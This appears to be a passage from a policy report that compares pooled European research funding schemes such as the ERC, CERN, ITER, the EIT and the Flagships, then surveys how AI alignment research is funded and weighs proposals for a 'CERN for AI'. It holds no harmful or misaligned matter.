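The €38 million grant is now running out. EBRAINS has taken part in other EU projects, including a pilot for sharing health data across Europe, but these fund particular tasks, not the whole platform. Pipa and colleagues thought EBRAINS would need more public support to grow. They also advised its managers to show private investors why it was worth paying for as it moved away from free access. This will be difficult because the tools' mixed software licences make them hard to sell as one product.

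EBRAINS has national nodes in 11 countries and a place on the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures' roadmap of priority facilities. The listing brings prestige but no guaranteed budget, so EBRAINS will probably depend more on national governments. The Flagships had trouble collecting money from the same governments, and EBRAINS could face a similar problem because researchers can use its open tools whether or not their own country pays for them.

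### The Innovation Partnerships and the Flagship label

Of the five Innovation Partnerships, the one for agriculture survived because it gained access to the EU's rural development funds. These now pay for its operational groups, in which farmers, advisers and researchers work together on a practical problem. The Commission merged the smart cities partnership with a related information service to form the Smart Cities Marketplace, which helps cities and investors find each other. The ageing partnership wound down around 2020, the year by which it had aimed to give people two extra years of healthy life. The water and raw materials partnerships seem to have faded away.

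The EU kept working on the Innovation Partnerships' subjects after the partnerships ended. The EIT has since set up KICs on health and active ageing, raw materials and food, and later added one on water. Unlike the partnerships, the KICs have grants to give out. The EU apparently remained interested in these problems but decided that coordination without money was not enough.

The Commission kept the Flagship label for graphene and quantum technologies but did not extend it to new subjects. It held the competition it had planned in 2016 and in 2019 awarded pilot grants in six subjects, including AI, solar energy and regenerative medicine, but none became a Flagship. Horizon Europe, which started in 2021, relied on partnerships and on five "missions" with public goals such as better cancer care.

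The most likely explanation is that national governments had little reason to want more Flagships. The Commission had expected them to provide half of the budget, but they provided far less, and they had little control over the research. Partnerships let them negotiate their contributions in advance, and missions let politicians choose goals that voters understand. The Human Brain Project's troubles can't have helped, but they were probably not decisive, since the Graphene Flagship had a good reputation and the Quantum Flagship had only just begun. Some of the pilot teams found other EU funding, so the pilots were not necessarily wasted.

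### The plans for 2028–2034

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 July 2025, sets out the next Framework Programme and does not name the EIT as a separate scheme. SwissCore thinks the Commission has combined the EIT with a smaller scheme for regional innovation networks, under the heading "Innovation Ecosystems". The evaluation of Horizon Europe had found that the two overlapped.

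| Innovation budget | 2021–2027 | Proposed for 2028–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| European Innovation Council | €10.1 billion | €34.4 billion |
| EIT and regional innovation networks | €3.5 billion | €4.3 billion |
| Total | €13.6 billion | €38.7 billion |

The second row shows the total minus the European Innovation Council's share. This remainder would grow by about a fifth before inflation, while the Council's budget would more than triple. The EIT would not necessarily lose money, but it would no longer have its own budget line, so its funding could shrink without anyone formally deciding to close it.

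The timing is awkward for the newer KICs. Those on health and raw materials began around 2015, so they would reach their 15-year limit about two years into the new programme. The water KIC was due to start in 2026. SwissCore reports much speculation about whether the KICs could continue in a new form.

The EIT's board had tried to influence the outcome. On 7 July 2025, nine days before the Commission published its proposal, the board adopted its own plan, *EIT 2.0 for a Competitive Europe* (EIT, 2025), which included a new model for the KICs with simpler governance. Outright closure now looks unlikely, because in 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on revising the EIT's founding law. In autumn 2026 the EIT also announced a €40 million call to support innovation in higher education.

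The Commission's approach to large partnerships is less consistent. It has acknowledged that Horizon Europe's collaborative research is hard to navigate, with 60 partnerships, six thematic clusters, five missions, and a work programme of 1,060 topics and actions that runs to more than 3,000 pages. It wants to simplify this, and has suggested that a single body could bring together the partnerships on cars. But it also wants to launch large "moonshot" projects. The Commission's *Horizon Europe 2028* names 11 areas for these, including a new particle collider, clean aviation, quantum computing, next-generation AI and ocean observation.

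As with the Quantum Flagship, the Commission has named the moonshots' subjects before anyone has written a detailed plan. If governments again have no obligation to pay their share, the moonshots could also have the Flagships' funding problem. Eleven subjects is a lot for projects meant to concentrate money.

Horizon Europe's budget and priorities are not settled. In June 2026, university groups protested against plans to cut the proposed €175 billion budget (Times Higher Education, *EU would 'regret' Horizon Europe budget cuts 'for years'*, 2026). On 10 November, the European Parliament's industry and research committee voted to raise it to €200 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, 2026). In 2025 prices, that is €177 billion, and the Commission's figure would be about €155 billion. The committee also wants a council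 of independent experts to help shape the research priorities, a change the European University Association welcomed in *European Parliament committee votes for an ambitious, independent and research-driven Horizon Europe*.

The committee's vote only sets out a position for negotiations with the member states. In late November, the European Parliament was still debating the EU's whole budget for 2028–2034, according to its *Plenary round-up* (2026). Until the two sides agree, a KIC that admits doctoral students in 2027 cannot promise them EIT money for most of their studies.

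## Pooled programmes built on other rules

The Innovation Partnerships, the KICs and the Flagships came from the European Commission within a few years of each other. Their faults could come from pooling itself or from how the Commission did it. Four other arrangements help to separate these explanations, because they also share the cost of research between countries but under different rules. The European Research Council (ERC) gives EU money to individual scientists. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France. In coordinated national calls, agencies rank proposals together and each pays its own researchers.

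| | ERC | CERN | ITER | Coordinated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Each applicant proposes one | Particle physics, with one main machine at a time | One fusion experiment | A topic the agencies agree on |
| Who decides | Panels of scientists | A council of member states | A council of members, and each member for its own parts | Experts rank, agencies pay |
| Who may receive money | Anyone who will work in Europe | The laboratory and its suppliers | Mostly companies in the member that pays | Researchers in the country that pays |
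| Length of funding | Usually up to five years | Permanent | 35-year agreement | Two to three years |
| Overhead | Agency costs about 2.3% of the budget | Hard to separate from the research | A central organisation and seven members' agencies | Up to several dozen agencies per call |

### The European Research Council

The ERC is the closest comparison, because its money comes from the Framework Programme, as the Flagships' did. It has no national quotas, and researchers of any nationality can propose their own subjects if they will work in the EU or an associated country. Scientific merit is the only criterion. Most grants support one lead researcher. The ERC had a budget of €3.1 billion for 2025 and has funded more than 18,000 projects since 2007 (ERC, 2026).

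The ERC's Scientific Council of 22 researchers sets the strategy and the rules for judging proposals. An independent committee of six selects its members and the Commission appoints them. A separate agency runs the competitions and pays the grants, under a steering committee on which Commission managers hold three of the five seats. The Commission therefore controls the agency, but scientists choose the projects, and they cannot apply in a competition they are judging, a rule the KICs lacked. The ERC's independence is not guaranteed, though. *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* (Grove, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed cutting the president's maximum term from eight years to four, which members of the European Parliament have resisted.

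The ERC has examined its finished projects more thoroughly than the EIT or the Flagships examined theirs. Between 2015 and 2022, panels of outside scientists reviewed a random sample of about 40% of its FP7 projects, two years after each project ended. According to the ERC Executive Agency's *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), the panels read the original plan, final report and publications, with citation data only as a supplement. They rated 20% of the projects as breakthroughs, 58% as major advances, 20% as incremental and 2% as making no appreciable contribution. To count as a breakthrough, a project had to change a field's accepted ideas or give the field a new way of working.

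These ratings are probably somewhat generous, because the ERC designed the exercise and published the results, and the reviewers knew that every project had won an ERC grant. But the rules excluded anyone who had helped make the original funding decision, and required each panel to include at least one member with no previous role in the ERC. A random sample is also much better evidence than a programme's own list of success stories.

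The bigger weakness, which the Flagship evaluations share, is that nobody reviewed what the rejected applicants went on to do. The ERC turns down 40% of its top-rated proposals purely for lack of money, so those applicants are a ready comparison group. If reviewers had rated their later work alongside the winners' without knowing who had won, they could have estimated what the grants added.

The ERC is cheap to run. Its founders wanted "lean and non-bureaucratic procedures", as the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of Horizon 2020 Annex 2* records. The ERC Executive Agency expected to spend €72.6 million on its own operations in 2025, according to its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026). This is about 2.3% of that year's budget.

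The figure leaves out applicants' time, which costs more, even under the ERC's simple rules. In the 2026 competition for Starting Grants, which support researchers early in their careers, the ERC (2026) selected 421 of 4,807 proposals, or 8.8%. On the Commission's estimates of a lone applicant's time, preparing all the proposals cost €140,000 to €180,000 per grant awarded. That is 9% to 12% of a €1.5 million grant, the normal maximum, or about four times the agency's share.

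Demand has also strained the review of proposals. Grove reports that panels used to discuss 50 to 150 proposals in a week and now face more than 250. In April 2026 the ERC announced longer waits before unsuccessful applicants could reapply, and withdrew most of the plan within two weeks after more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against it.

### Two criticisms of the ERC

The ERC's money is concentrated in richer countries. Greece, Portugal and the 13 states that have joined the EU since 2004 have a quarter of the EU's population but win about 5% of the grants, according to the ERC Scientific Council's *Widening excellence* (2026). Their success rates range from 1% to 7%, compared with 16% in the Netherlands. Denmark has won 355 grants and Slovakia, which has a similar population, has won two.

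Weaker research may explain these gaps only in part. Estonia's share of the world's most cited papers is similar to Denmark's, yet its ERC success rate is half as high. In Czechia, volunteers began mentoring applicants in 2010, and in the 2024 competition for mid-career researchers the country had the highest success rate in Europe. The result of one competition could be luck, but it suggests that preparation explains some of the gap.

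The ERC Scientific Council refuses to change the criterion and instead offers mentoring and visits to successful teams. Lithuania has set aside €6 million of its EU regional funds for people who applied to the ERC or the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme. The Lithuanian fund helps a weaker country without changing how panels rank proposals, and resembles the EU's separate budget for widening participation.

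Despite this concentration of grants, the Commission has proposed nearly doubling the ERC's budget, from €16 billion to €31 billion. Governments may tolerate the imbalance partly because they never receive a separate bill for the ERC. Their money goes into the general EU budget, which also pays for farming and regional development, so a country that wins few grants can still do well overall. A separate international fund would not have other spending to offset an uneven distribution of grants.

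The second criticism is that peer review is cautious. When fewer than one proposal in ten wins, a single sceptical reviewer can block an unusual idea. The economists Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan studied ERC applicants and found that early-career researchers with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win than those without one. But the ERC's reviewers classed about 65% of finished projects as high in both risk and potential gain, and found that these were more likely to produce breakthroughs. They already knew the results when they judged the risk, however, and a surprising success can easily make a project look riskier than it was.

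Some scientists want the first stage of judging to cover only the idea. Henrik Toft Simonsen, a plant biologist, told Grove that this stage should ignore the applicant's CV. Since 2024 the ERC has gone part of the way, with a formal rule that the proposal counts for more than the CV.

### CERN

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has about 25 member states. Each pays in proportion to its national income, so Germany, the largest contributor, provides about a fifth of a budget of well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each state has one vote in the governing council, whatever it pays. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983, but few have.

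CERN builds and runs accelerators, machines that make particles collide at very high energies, and does not award research grants. Universities and national funders pay most of the physicists who use the accelerators. CERN's overhead is hard to compare with a grant programme's because its engineers and buildings are the service it provides.

CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. The machine started in 2008 and led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. In 2001 the management disclosed that it would cost several hundred million Swiss francs more than planned, and the start slipped by about three years. But CERN controlled a single budget, so it could borrow and cut other research to finish the machine.

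CERN also controlled the design. Three companies, in France, Germany and Italy, built the collider's 1,232 main magnets to CERN's specification. CERN bought the superconducting cable and supplied it to all three. If one company had failed, the others could have made its magnets.

The agreed goal probably explains much of this record. Physicists had a theory that predicted the Higgs boson, and they had calculated that the theory would break down at the collider's energies unless the Higgs or something in its place existed. Finding the particle and ruling it out would both have been discoveries. Few fields can offer a government a test that is useful whatever the result, and neuroscientists could not in 2013. People who want to copy CERN for AI would need to show that their field has a comparable test.

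CERN's history supports this, because its rules have worked less smoothly without agreement. In the 1960s it planned a larger accelerator at a new site. Governments competed to host it, and in 1968 Britain refused to take part. The dispute ended only when John Adams, who led the project, proposed building it beside the existing laboratory for less money, and the council approved that plan in 1971. Today physicists disagree about a 91-kilometre successor to the collider, which CERN estimated in 2025 would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, partly because no theory guarantees that it would find a new particle.

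However, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory is evidence that CERN's rules can work without one big goal. European governments created it in 1974 on CERN's model, with income-based contributions and a council of member states. It studies many questions at several sites, limits most scientists' contracts to nine years, and has an excellent reputation. An agreed goal therefore seems to matter most when a programme has to commit nearly all its resources to one machine.

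### Geographic return and ITER

Governments that pay for a shared laboratory usually want some of the contracts. CERN meets this demand without paying higher prices. It normally buys from the lowest bidder that meets its specification, but a company from a country that has had few contracts can win by matching that bid if its own was no more than 20% higher.

The European Space Agency applies geographic return more strictly. It divides each country's share of contracts by its share of contributions and tries to keep the ratio close to one. A country that pays 10% of the cost and receives 8% of the contracts has a ratio of 0.8 and can expect more work. The rule encourages governments to contribute, because the money comes back to their own industry, but it also makes contractors choose some suppliers for their nationality.

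ITER's members mostly contribute parts rather than money, which is known as contributing in kind. The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States bear about 9% each. Each member's own agency orders its parts, usually from companies at home. The ITER Organization, the central body in France, is responsible for the overall design and assembles the parts, but doesn't hold most of the contracts.

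The members did this partly for money and partly so that each one's industry would learn how to build a fusion reactor. They therefore divided work that one supplier could have done. Europe and South Korea share production of the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. Europe and Japan each made about half of the largest magnets, and six members produced superconducting material for them.

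A division like this weakens the centre in three ways. The centre cannot easily replace a slow supplier, because the supplier belongs to a member. A design change can raise one member's costs, so the engineers have to negotiate over who will pay. A late part from one member leaves the others waiting. In 2013 an official management review urged the members to align the interests of the central organisation and their own agencies. In 2015, almost nine years after signing the agreement, the members gave the director-general more authority and set up a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

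The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Fusion Energy* (2007) that the ITER Organization faced management challenges and that the Energy Department had no definitive, independently checked estimate of what the United States would pay. By 2014 the estimated American cost had grown by almost $3 billion, to about $4 billion, partly because hardware designs had become more detailed and more expensive. The expected completion date of the American share had slipped by 20 years. The GAO concluded that the department could not set a reliable budget, partly because its estimates depended on an "unreliable international schedule".

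Those costs competed with research at home. In 2014 ITER received $199.5 million, about 40% of the American fusion budget, according to the GAO.

The whole project has slipped in the same way. The members first expected the reactor to start in 2016, and revised plans in 2010, 2016 and 2024 moved the date to 2019, 2025 and 2034. The 2024 revision also added about €5 billion to the cost.

Nobody knows the full cost of ITER, because each member accounts for its own parts. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* explains that a €4.6 billion estimate from 2016 covered only the central organisation and left out the members' components, which make up more than 80% of the total. In 2018 the US Energy Department put the whole cost at $65 billion, about three times the ITER Organization's figure.

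The arrangement also duplicates administration. The ITER Organization had 1,066 staff in 2023 and spent €180 million on them. Many are engineers, so not all of this is overhead, but each member also pays for its own agency to manage its contracts.

ITER's delays also have causes other than in-kind supply. Nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size, the French nuclear regulator had to approve it, and the pandemic interrupted work. In 2022 engineers found faults in chamber sections and cooling pipes that had already arrived, which could have happened with any buyer. In-kind supply can also succeed. Universities and institutes in dozens of countries built most of the Large Hadron Collider's detectors, the instruments that record the collisions, and paid for them largely from national funds. Their own research depended on the detectors working, whereas an ITER supplier can fulfil its contract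 even if the reactor never runs.

### When a national pot runs out

Coordinated calls, which EU officials call "virtual common pots", are the extreme form of geographic return, because each country funds only its own researchers. Hünermund and Licht (2016), in *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*, report that 80% of European joint programming initiatives work this way, partly because it reduces the need for governments to agree on common legal rules for grants.

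The main fault appears when international teams apply, because one country without money can block a whole project. Suppose countries A, B and C each set aside €2 million, each project partner costs €1 million, and experts rank four proposals.

| Rank | Partners | Common pot | Coordinated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two from A, one from B | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | One each from A, B and C | Funded | Rejected, A has no money left |
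| 3 | One from B, one from C | Rejected, pot is empty | Funded |
| 4 | One from A, one from C | Rejected, pot is empty | Rejected, A has no money left |

The common pot spends its €6 million on the two best proposals. The coordinated call funds the first and third and leaves €1 million of C's money unspent, because C has no partner left.

A small amount of flexible money would solve this. Suppose the EU adds €1 million. If it gives each country a third, none can pay for another partner and the second proposal still fails. If it spends the money on A's partner in the second proposal, the call funds the same two projects as the common pot would.

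ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* also says, in general terms, that sharing EU money in proportion to national budgets can shorten the list of funded projects, and that using all of it to fill funding gaps usually gives the longest list. ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* advises agencies not to insist on equal shares and suggests a flexible range of about 40% to 75%.

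ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015) reports that the EU's contribution counted only projects ranked above the first one left unfunded. If the second-ranked proposal went unfunded, the contribution would cover the first but not the third. Agencies responded by adding money after seeing the early applications, or by limiting how many proposals reached the second stage. Some planned to use scores that would produce many ties, so that they could choose the tied project they could afford. This avoids formally skipping a higher-ranked project, but it makes the ranking less informative.

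*M-ERA.NET*, a materials research network, brought together 36 funders from 28 countries for its 2024 call. The *Results of M-ERA.NET Call 2024* show that 84 full proposals passed the expert evaluation and 31 received about €31 million in total. The final choice depended on national budgets and rules. The published results don't include the ranking, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other 53 lost to lower-ranked projects. On average, each funder contributed less than €1 million and still had to check applicants against its own rules.

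The call spread money much more evenly than the ERC. Researchers from countries that have joined the EU since 2004 made up 38% of funded participants and led 45% of projects.

Economists have measured the losses caused by national pots in one programme, Eurostars, which 33 countries ran for small and medium-sized companies with €472 million for 2008–2013. Its experts scored all proposals on one scale, but a good proposal could go unfunded because a partner's country had run out of money. Some companies therefore missed out for reasons unrelated to the quality of their projects, which provided the comparison group that the Flagships and KICs lacked.

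Hünermund and Czarnitzki (2019), in *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, found that the grants had no average effect on jobs or sales. The effect was positive for the best projects, though, and they estimated that a common pot would have created 53% more jobs. An earlier version put the extra cost per job at 27%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A large percentage increase in a small effect may also mean only a few jobs. The direction is easier to trust, because funding weaker projects reduces the total benefit wherever better projects have larger effects. The earlier version also simulated a compromise, in which the Commission's quarter of the money formed a common pot and the rest stayed national, and this avoided much of the loss.

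*The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production* (Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens) uses the same accident of funding to study 682 scientists who applied to Eurostars. Those who won funding did not publish significantly more overall, but they published about 25% more papers with companies, and some of this difference remained a decade later.

### Which rules go with good results

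Pooling alone doesn't explain the faults of the EU's schemes. The ERC draws on the same treasuries as the Human Brain Project and has had no comparable revolt, no consortium bargaining over shares and no inflated matching money. It avoids these problems partly by attempting less. It can't build a shared data platform across several countries or commission research on a question no applicant has chosen.

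CERN and ITER each have one main site, a goal that most physicists in the field accepted, and a council of governments. The clearest difference is who buys the parts, and CERN, which has a single buyer, has the better record. The ERC and the coordinated calls both use experts to rank proposals, but only the ERC can always follow the ranking. In both pairs, the results look better where countries gave up control over where their money went.

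A common pot is not enough, however. The KICs and the Human Brain Project's core also had one, and they ran into trouble because recipients could influence how the money was divided. The ERC keeps its judges apart from the applicants, and CERN's council consists of governments, not the laboratory's own departments. Long-term funding doesn't distinguish the good cases from the bad either, since ITER has a 35-year agreement. Overheads can't be compared, because only the ERC publishes a figure comparable to those of other grant programmes.

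Four hand-picked cases cannot prove that any of these rules caused the results. CERN and ITER also differ in technology and politics, and the ERC funds people who were already successful. Only the Eurostars studies compare similar projects with and without funding, and they cover one rule in a programme for small companies. Choosing the European Space Agency instead of ITER would have linked strict geographic return to a success, the landing on a comet.

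## How alignment research is funded today

Philanthropies, AI companies and a few governments already fund alignment research. What an international fund could add depends on how much they spend and what work they leave unfunded.

### What alignment researchers do

Besides getting AI systems to do what people intend, alignment researchers try to prevent harmful side effects and keep the systems under human control. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives three examples of current work:

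- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how designers could shape an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
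- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

LawZero's project should produce a working system, the economists' project a theory, and the Stanford project a training technique. No single measure of success would fit all three, so a panel would find it hard to rank them.

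### Who pays

The best recent figures are for philanthropies. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), according to a digest on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Coefficient Giving's public database shows only $324.3 million for its whole AI fund, so adding up published grants misses some of the money.

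*AI safety funder bulletin* collects figures for other large donors from whatever they have made public.

| Funder | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Its own statement |
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60 million in 2025 | A staff member's post |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $354 million in 2026 | Growth in a total on its website up to June, doubled |
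| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million in 2026 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned | Its announcement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Announcement of one programme |

The figures for 2026 are rough, because Longview may give less in the second half of the year than in the first, and a job advertisement is weak evidence of what a donor will spend. For 2025, Coefficient Giving and Longview together account for more than $410 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million for 2019 from donors in the effective altruism movement, including Coefficient Giving. The two totals cover different donors and may define AI safety differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

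Much of the $410 million pays for things other than alignment research, such as security work and training programmes. About 85% of the total came from Coefficient Giving, so the field depends heavily on the judgement of one organisation. A government fund could be useful simply by providing a second opinion on what to fund.

Coefficient Giving also has more staff for its money than the EIT had. Its AI-focused grant teams have 43 people, or about $8 million of these commitments per person. The true figure may be higher, because the same people probably also handle AI policy grants, but it is still far below the €36 million per officer that the EIT had in 2016.

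AI companies employ many alignment researchers, but totals based on grants leave out their salaries and computing, which is probably the largest gap in the figures. Companies also pay for some outside work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a British-led programme, and the AI company Thinking Machines offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Such credits steer researchers towards problems they can study with the company's product.

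### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest existing thing to an international alignment fund. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others joined later and raised the total to £27 million, or about $36 million. That total is less than a tenth of what the two philanthropies gave in 2025, and part of it is philanthropic or company money.

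Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. By a rough count, only about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, so many of the applicants must have come from other fields. UK AISI wanted to attract people from other fields, and it funded mathematicians and economists as well as computer scientists.

It chose the projects in two stages. Staff first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the final 60. The average grant was about £450,000.

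The two-stage application process probably saved applicants a lot of time. If a first application takes three days and a full one takes 15, the 800 first applications and 101 full ones took about 65 days of work per grant awarded. If all 800 applicants had written full applications, the total would have been 200 days per grant.

The Alignment Project resembles a common pot because researchers from many countries could compete for the same grants. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the total. The announcement does not give the size of the other partners' contributions, so it is hard to know how much foreign governments put in or whether they attached conditions.

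Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the advisory board includes Bengio, whose non-profit later won a grant, and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. UK AISI says the expert reviewers and moderation board chose the grant recipients, and nothing suggests that either man influenced the choice. But the advisory board's membership illustrates how hard it is, in a small field, to find qualified advisers with no stake in the grants or findings.

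Besides grants, the project offers researchers cloud computing, including up to £5 million in credits, and lets start-ups seek venture capital, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. UK AISI's alignment team also advises grant holders during their projects. A new fund would find this advice harder to copy, because it requires people who do alignment research themselves.

It is too early to judge the research, but the project has already shown how fragile such a fund can be. When UK AISI announced the winners, it said the next round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grant schemes. Applicants who prepared for the second round lost that time, and the foreign partners had no separate body that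 could have run it.

UK AISI also runs smaller schemes. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers in Britain and abroad. Under the published timetable, applicants get a decision in eight to ten weeks, much faster than under Horizon Europe. The fund sensibly asks for research that would not otherwise happen (additionality), but applicants have an obvious reason to say their work qualifies.

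### The network of AI institutes

Governments cooperate more widely on testing AI than on funding alignment research. In November 2024 several formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

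The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does what its new name describes. Its members compare how they test AI models so that a result from one country means the same in another. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model to perform as well as it can, and which records to keep. The guide builds on an American one, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

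This is useful but modest. A benchmark can show that a model deceives its users, but other researchers have to find out how to stop it. The network has published guidance and essays but has not announced a joint research budget. In this respect it resembles the European Innovation Partnerships, though its goal is much narrower and a written guide is easier to finish.

The network's members also have their own interests. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote that the US institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). Every government does this to some degree, but it suggests that members would find it harder to agree on a pooled budget than on a technical guide.

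### The EU's calls

The EU has a much larger research budget than the Alignment Project, but spends little of it explicitly on alignment. In November 2025 the European Commission launched the pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, with €107 million from Horizon Europe. The Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual institute" that will help scientists apply AI to problems such as cancer treatment and earthquake prediction.

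Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) lists the planned spending: €30 million for AI models in areas such as materials and climate science, €28 million for networks of researchers, €30 million for doctoral training, €32 million for laboratory automation and €3 million for a secretariat. These add up to €123 million, so the official total may exclude some of the money. Another €600 million from Horizon Europe will help pay for very large computing centres called gigafactories.

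One part of RAISE, the "Science for AI" pillar, is closer to alignment. It is to fund a consortium of leading European institutes to work on fundamental questions about AI itself (CORDIS, *Apply AI*). That could include alignment, but also research that only makes models more capable. The EU's largest ambitions are about capability. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

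Some researchers doubt that Horizon Europe suits such a fast-moving subject. Science|Business reported that RAISE projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory pointed out that some current Horizon projects had fixed their plans before ChatGPT came out and had little freedom to change them. The EU's research commissioner has said she wants scientists to be able to change course during a project.

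### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The Commission presents RAISE as its answer to calls for a "CERN for AI", which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in July 2024. Hoos and Irgens, who lead an association of European AI laboratories, reject this in *The European Commission is playing with words*. They argue that CERN succeeded because it had a treaty, stable public money, independence and a single main site. RAISE has none of these. Hoos and Irgens have an interest in the matter, since their members would be natural candidates to work at a real CERN for AI, but their description of RAISE is accurate.

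The phrase covers very different plans. Some people mean a safety laboratory that would test models built by others. Others want Europe to build its own advanced AI, and a few want the leading companies to merge their efforts.

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The institution it proposes would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, about a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget. About €25 billion would go to data centres. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money in advance, and the founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

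A programme would go through these steps:

1. A programme director applies with an idea and spends three months refining it and defending it before outside experts.
2. The management decides how sensitive the research is.
3. Ordinary programmes go to a network of universities and companies, which the director coordinates. Sensitive ones go to a secure team in the institution's own buildings.
4. After five to seven years the programme ends, and the institution publishes or licenses the results.

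Politicians from the member countries would sit on the board and set the strategy, advised by two independent panels, but would not choose projects. The think tank's reason is that countries with power over individual grants might favour their own industries, a concern the history of pooled programmes supports. The fixed end dates would also avoid some of the trouble the EIT had in closing anything.

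For alignment, the blueprint's main weakness is that it has several purposes. It reserves at least 25% of resources for foundational research, such as understanding what happens inside a model. That could mean more than €7.5 billion, far more than all the grants in the table above. But the rest could go to building large models, applications and hardware. Pataki and Reddel, two of the people behind the blueprint, defend the cost in *EU needs a CERN moment* mainly by arguing that Europe risks missing the next technology boom. If money ran short, safety research would have to compete with the goal of catching that boom inside the same institution.

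The budget might also be too small to keep up with private companies. The blueprint notes that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The think tank argues that better methods matter more than they used to, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which succeeded with relatively few resources. This may be right, but advanced chips last about four years, so member countries would soon have to pay for most of the equipment again.

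Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, discussed a version devoted to safety research. It would depend on companies for access to their most capable models, and its researchers would work further from where new problems first appear. Big technology companies might also gain too much influence over it. A laboratory that held copies of several companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

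*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that the version governments might actually fund, a new laboratory that trails the leading companies, would do little for safety. Merging the leading companies would help, it argues, but they are unlikely to agree. The essay instead recommends binding international limits on AI, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because it considers enforcement a bigger problem than a lack of research. But inspectors would need reliable ways to tell whether a system is safe, and alignment researchers are still trying to develop them. Limits and research could therefore both be necessary.

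Brundage, who supports a merger, wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" because nobody has a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

### Why governments might pay too little

As with other research whose benefits cross borders, each government pays the whole cost of its own alignment research but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose countries A and B can each fund a €10 million project that makes AI safer everywhere and is worth €8 million to each country. The table shows each country's net gain in millions of euros.

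| | B funds a project | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A funds a project | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A loses 2, B gains 8 |
| A does not | A gains 8, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

If B funds a project, A gains €8 million by not paying and €6 million by paying. If B doesn't pay, A loses €2 million by paying. A is therefore better off not paying, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So neither pays and neither gains anything, although each would have gained €6 million if both had paid. An agreement to pay together solves the problem if each can trust the other to keep it.

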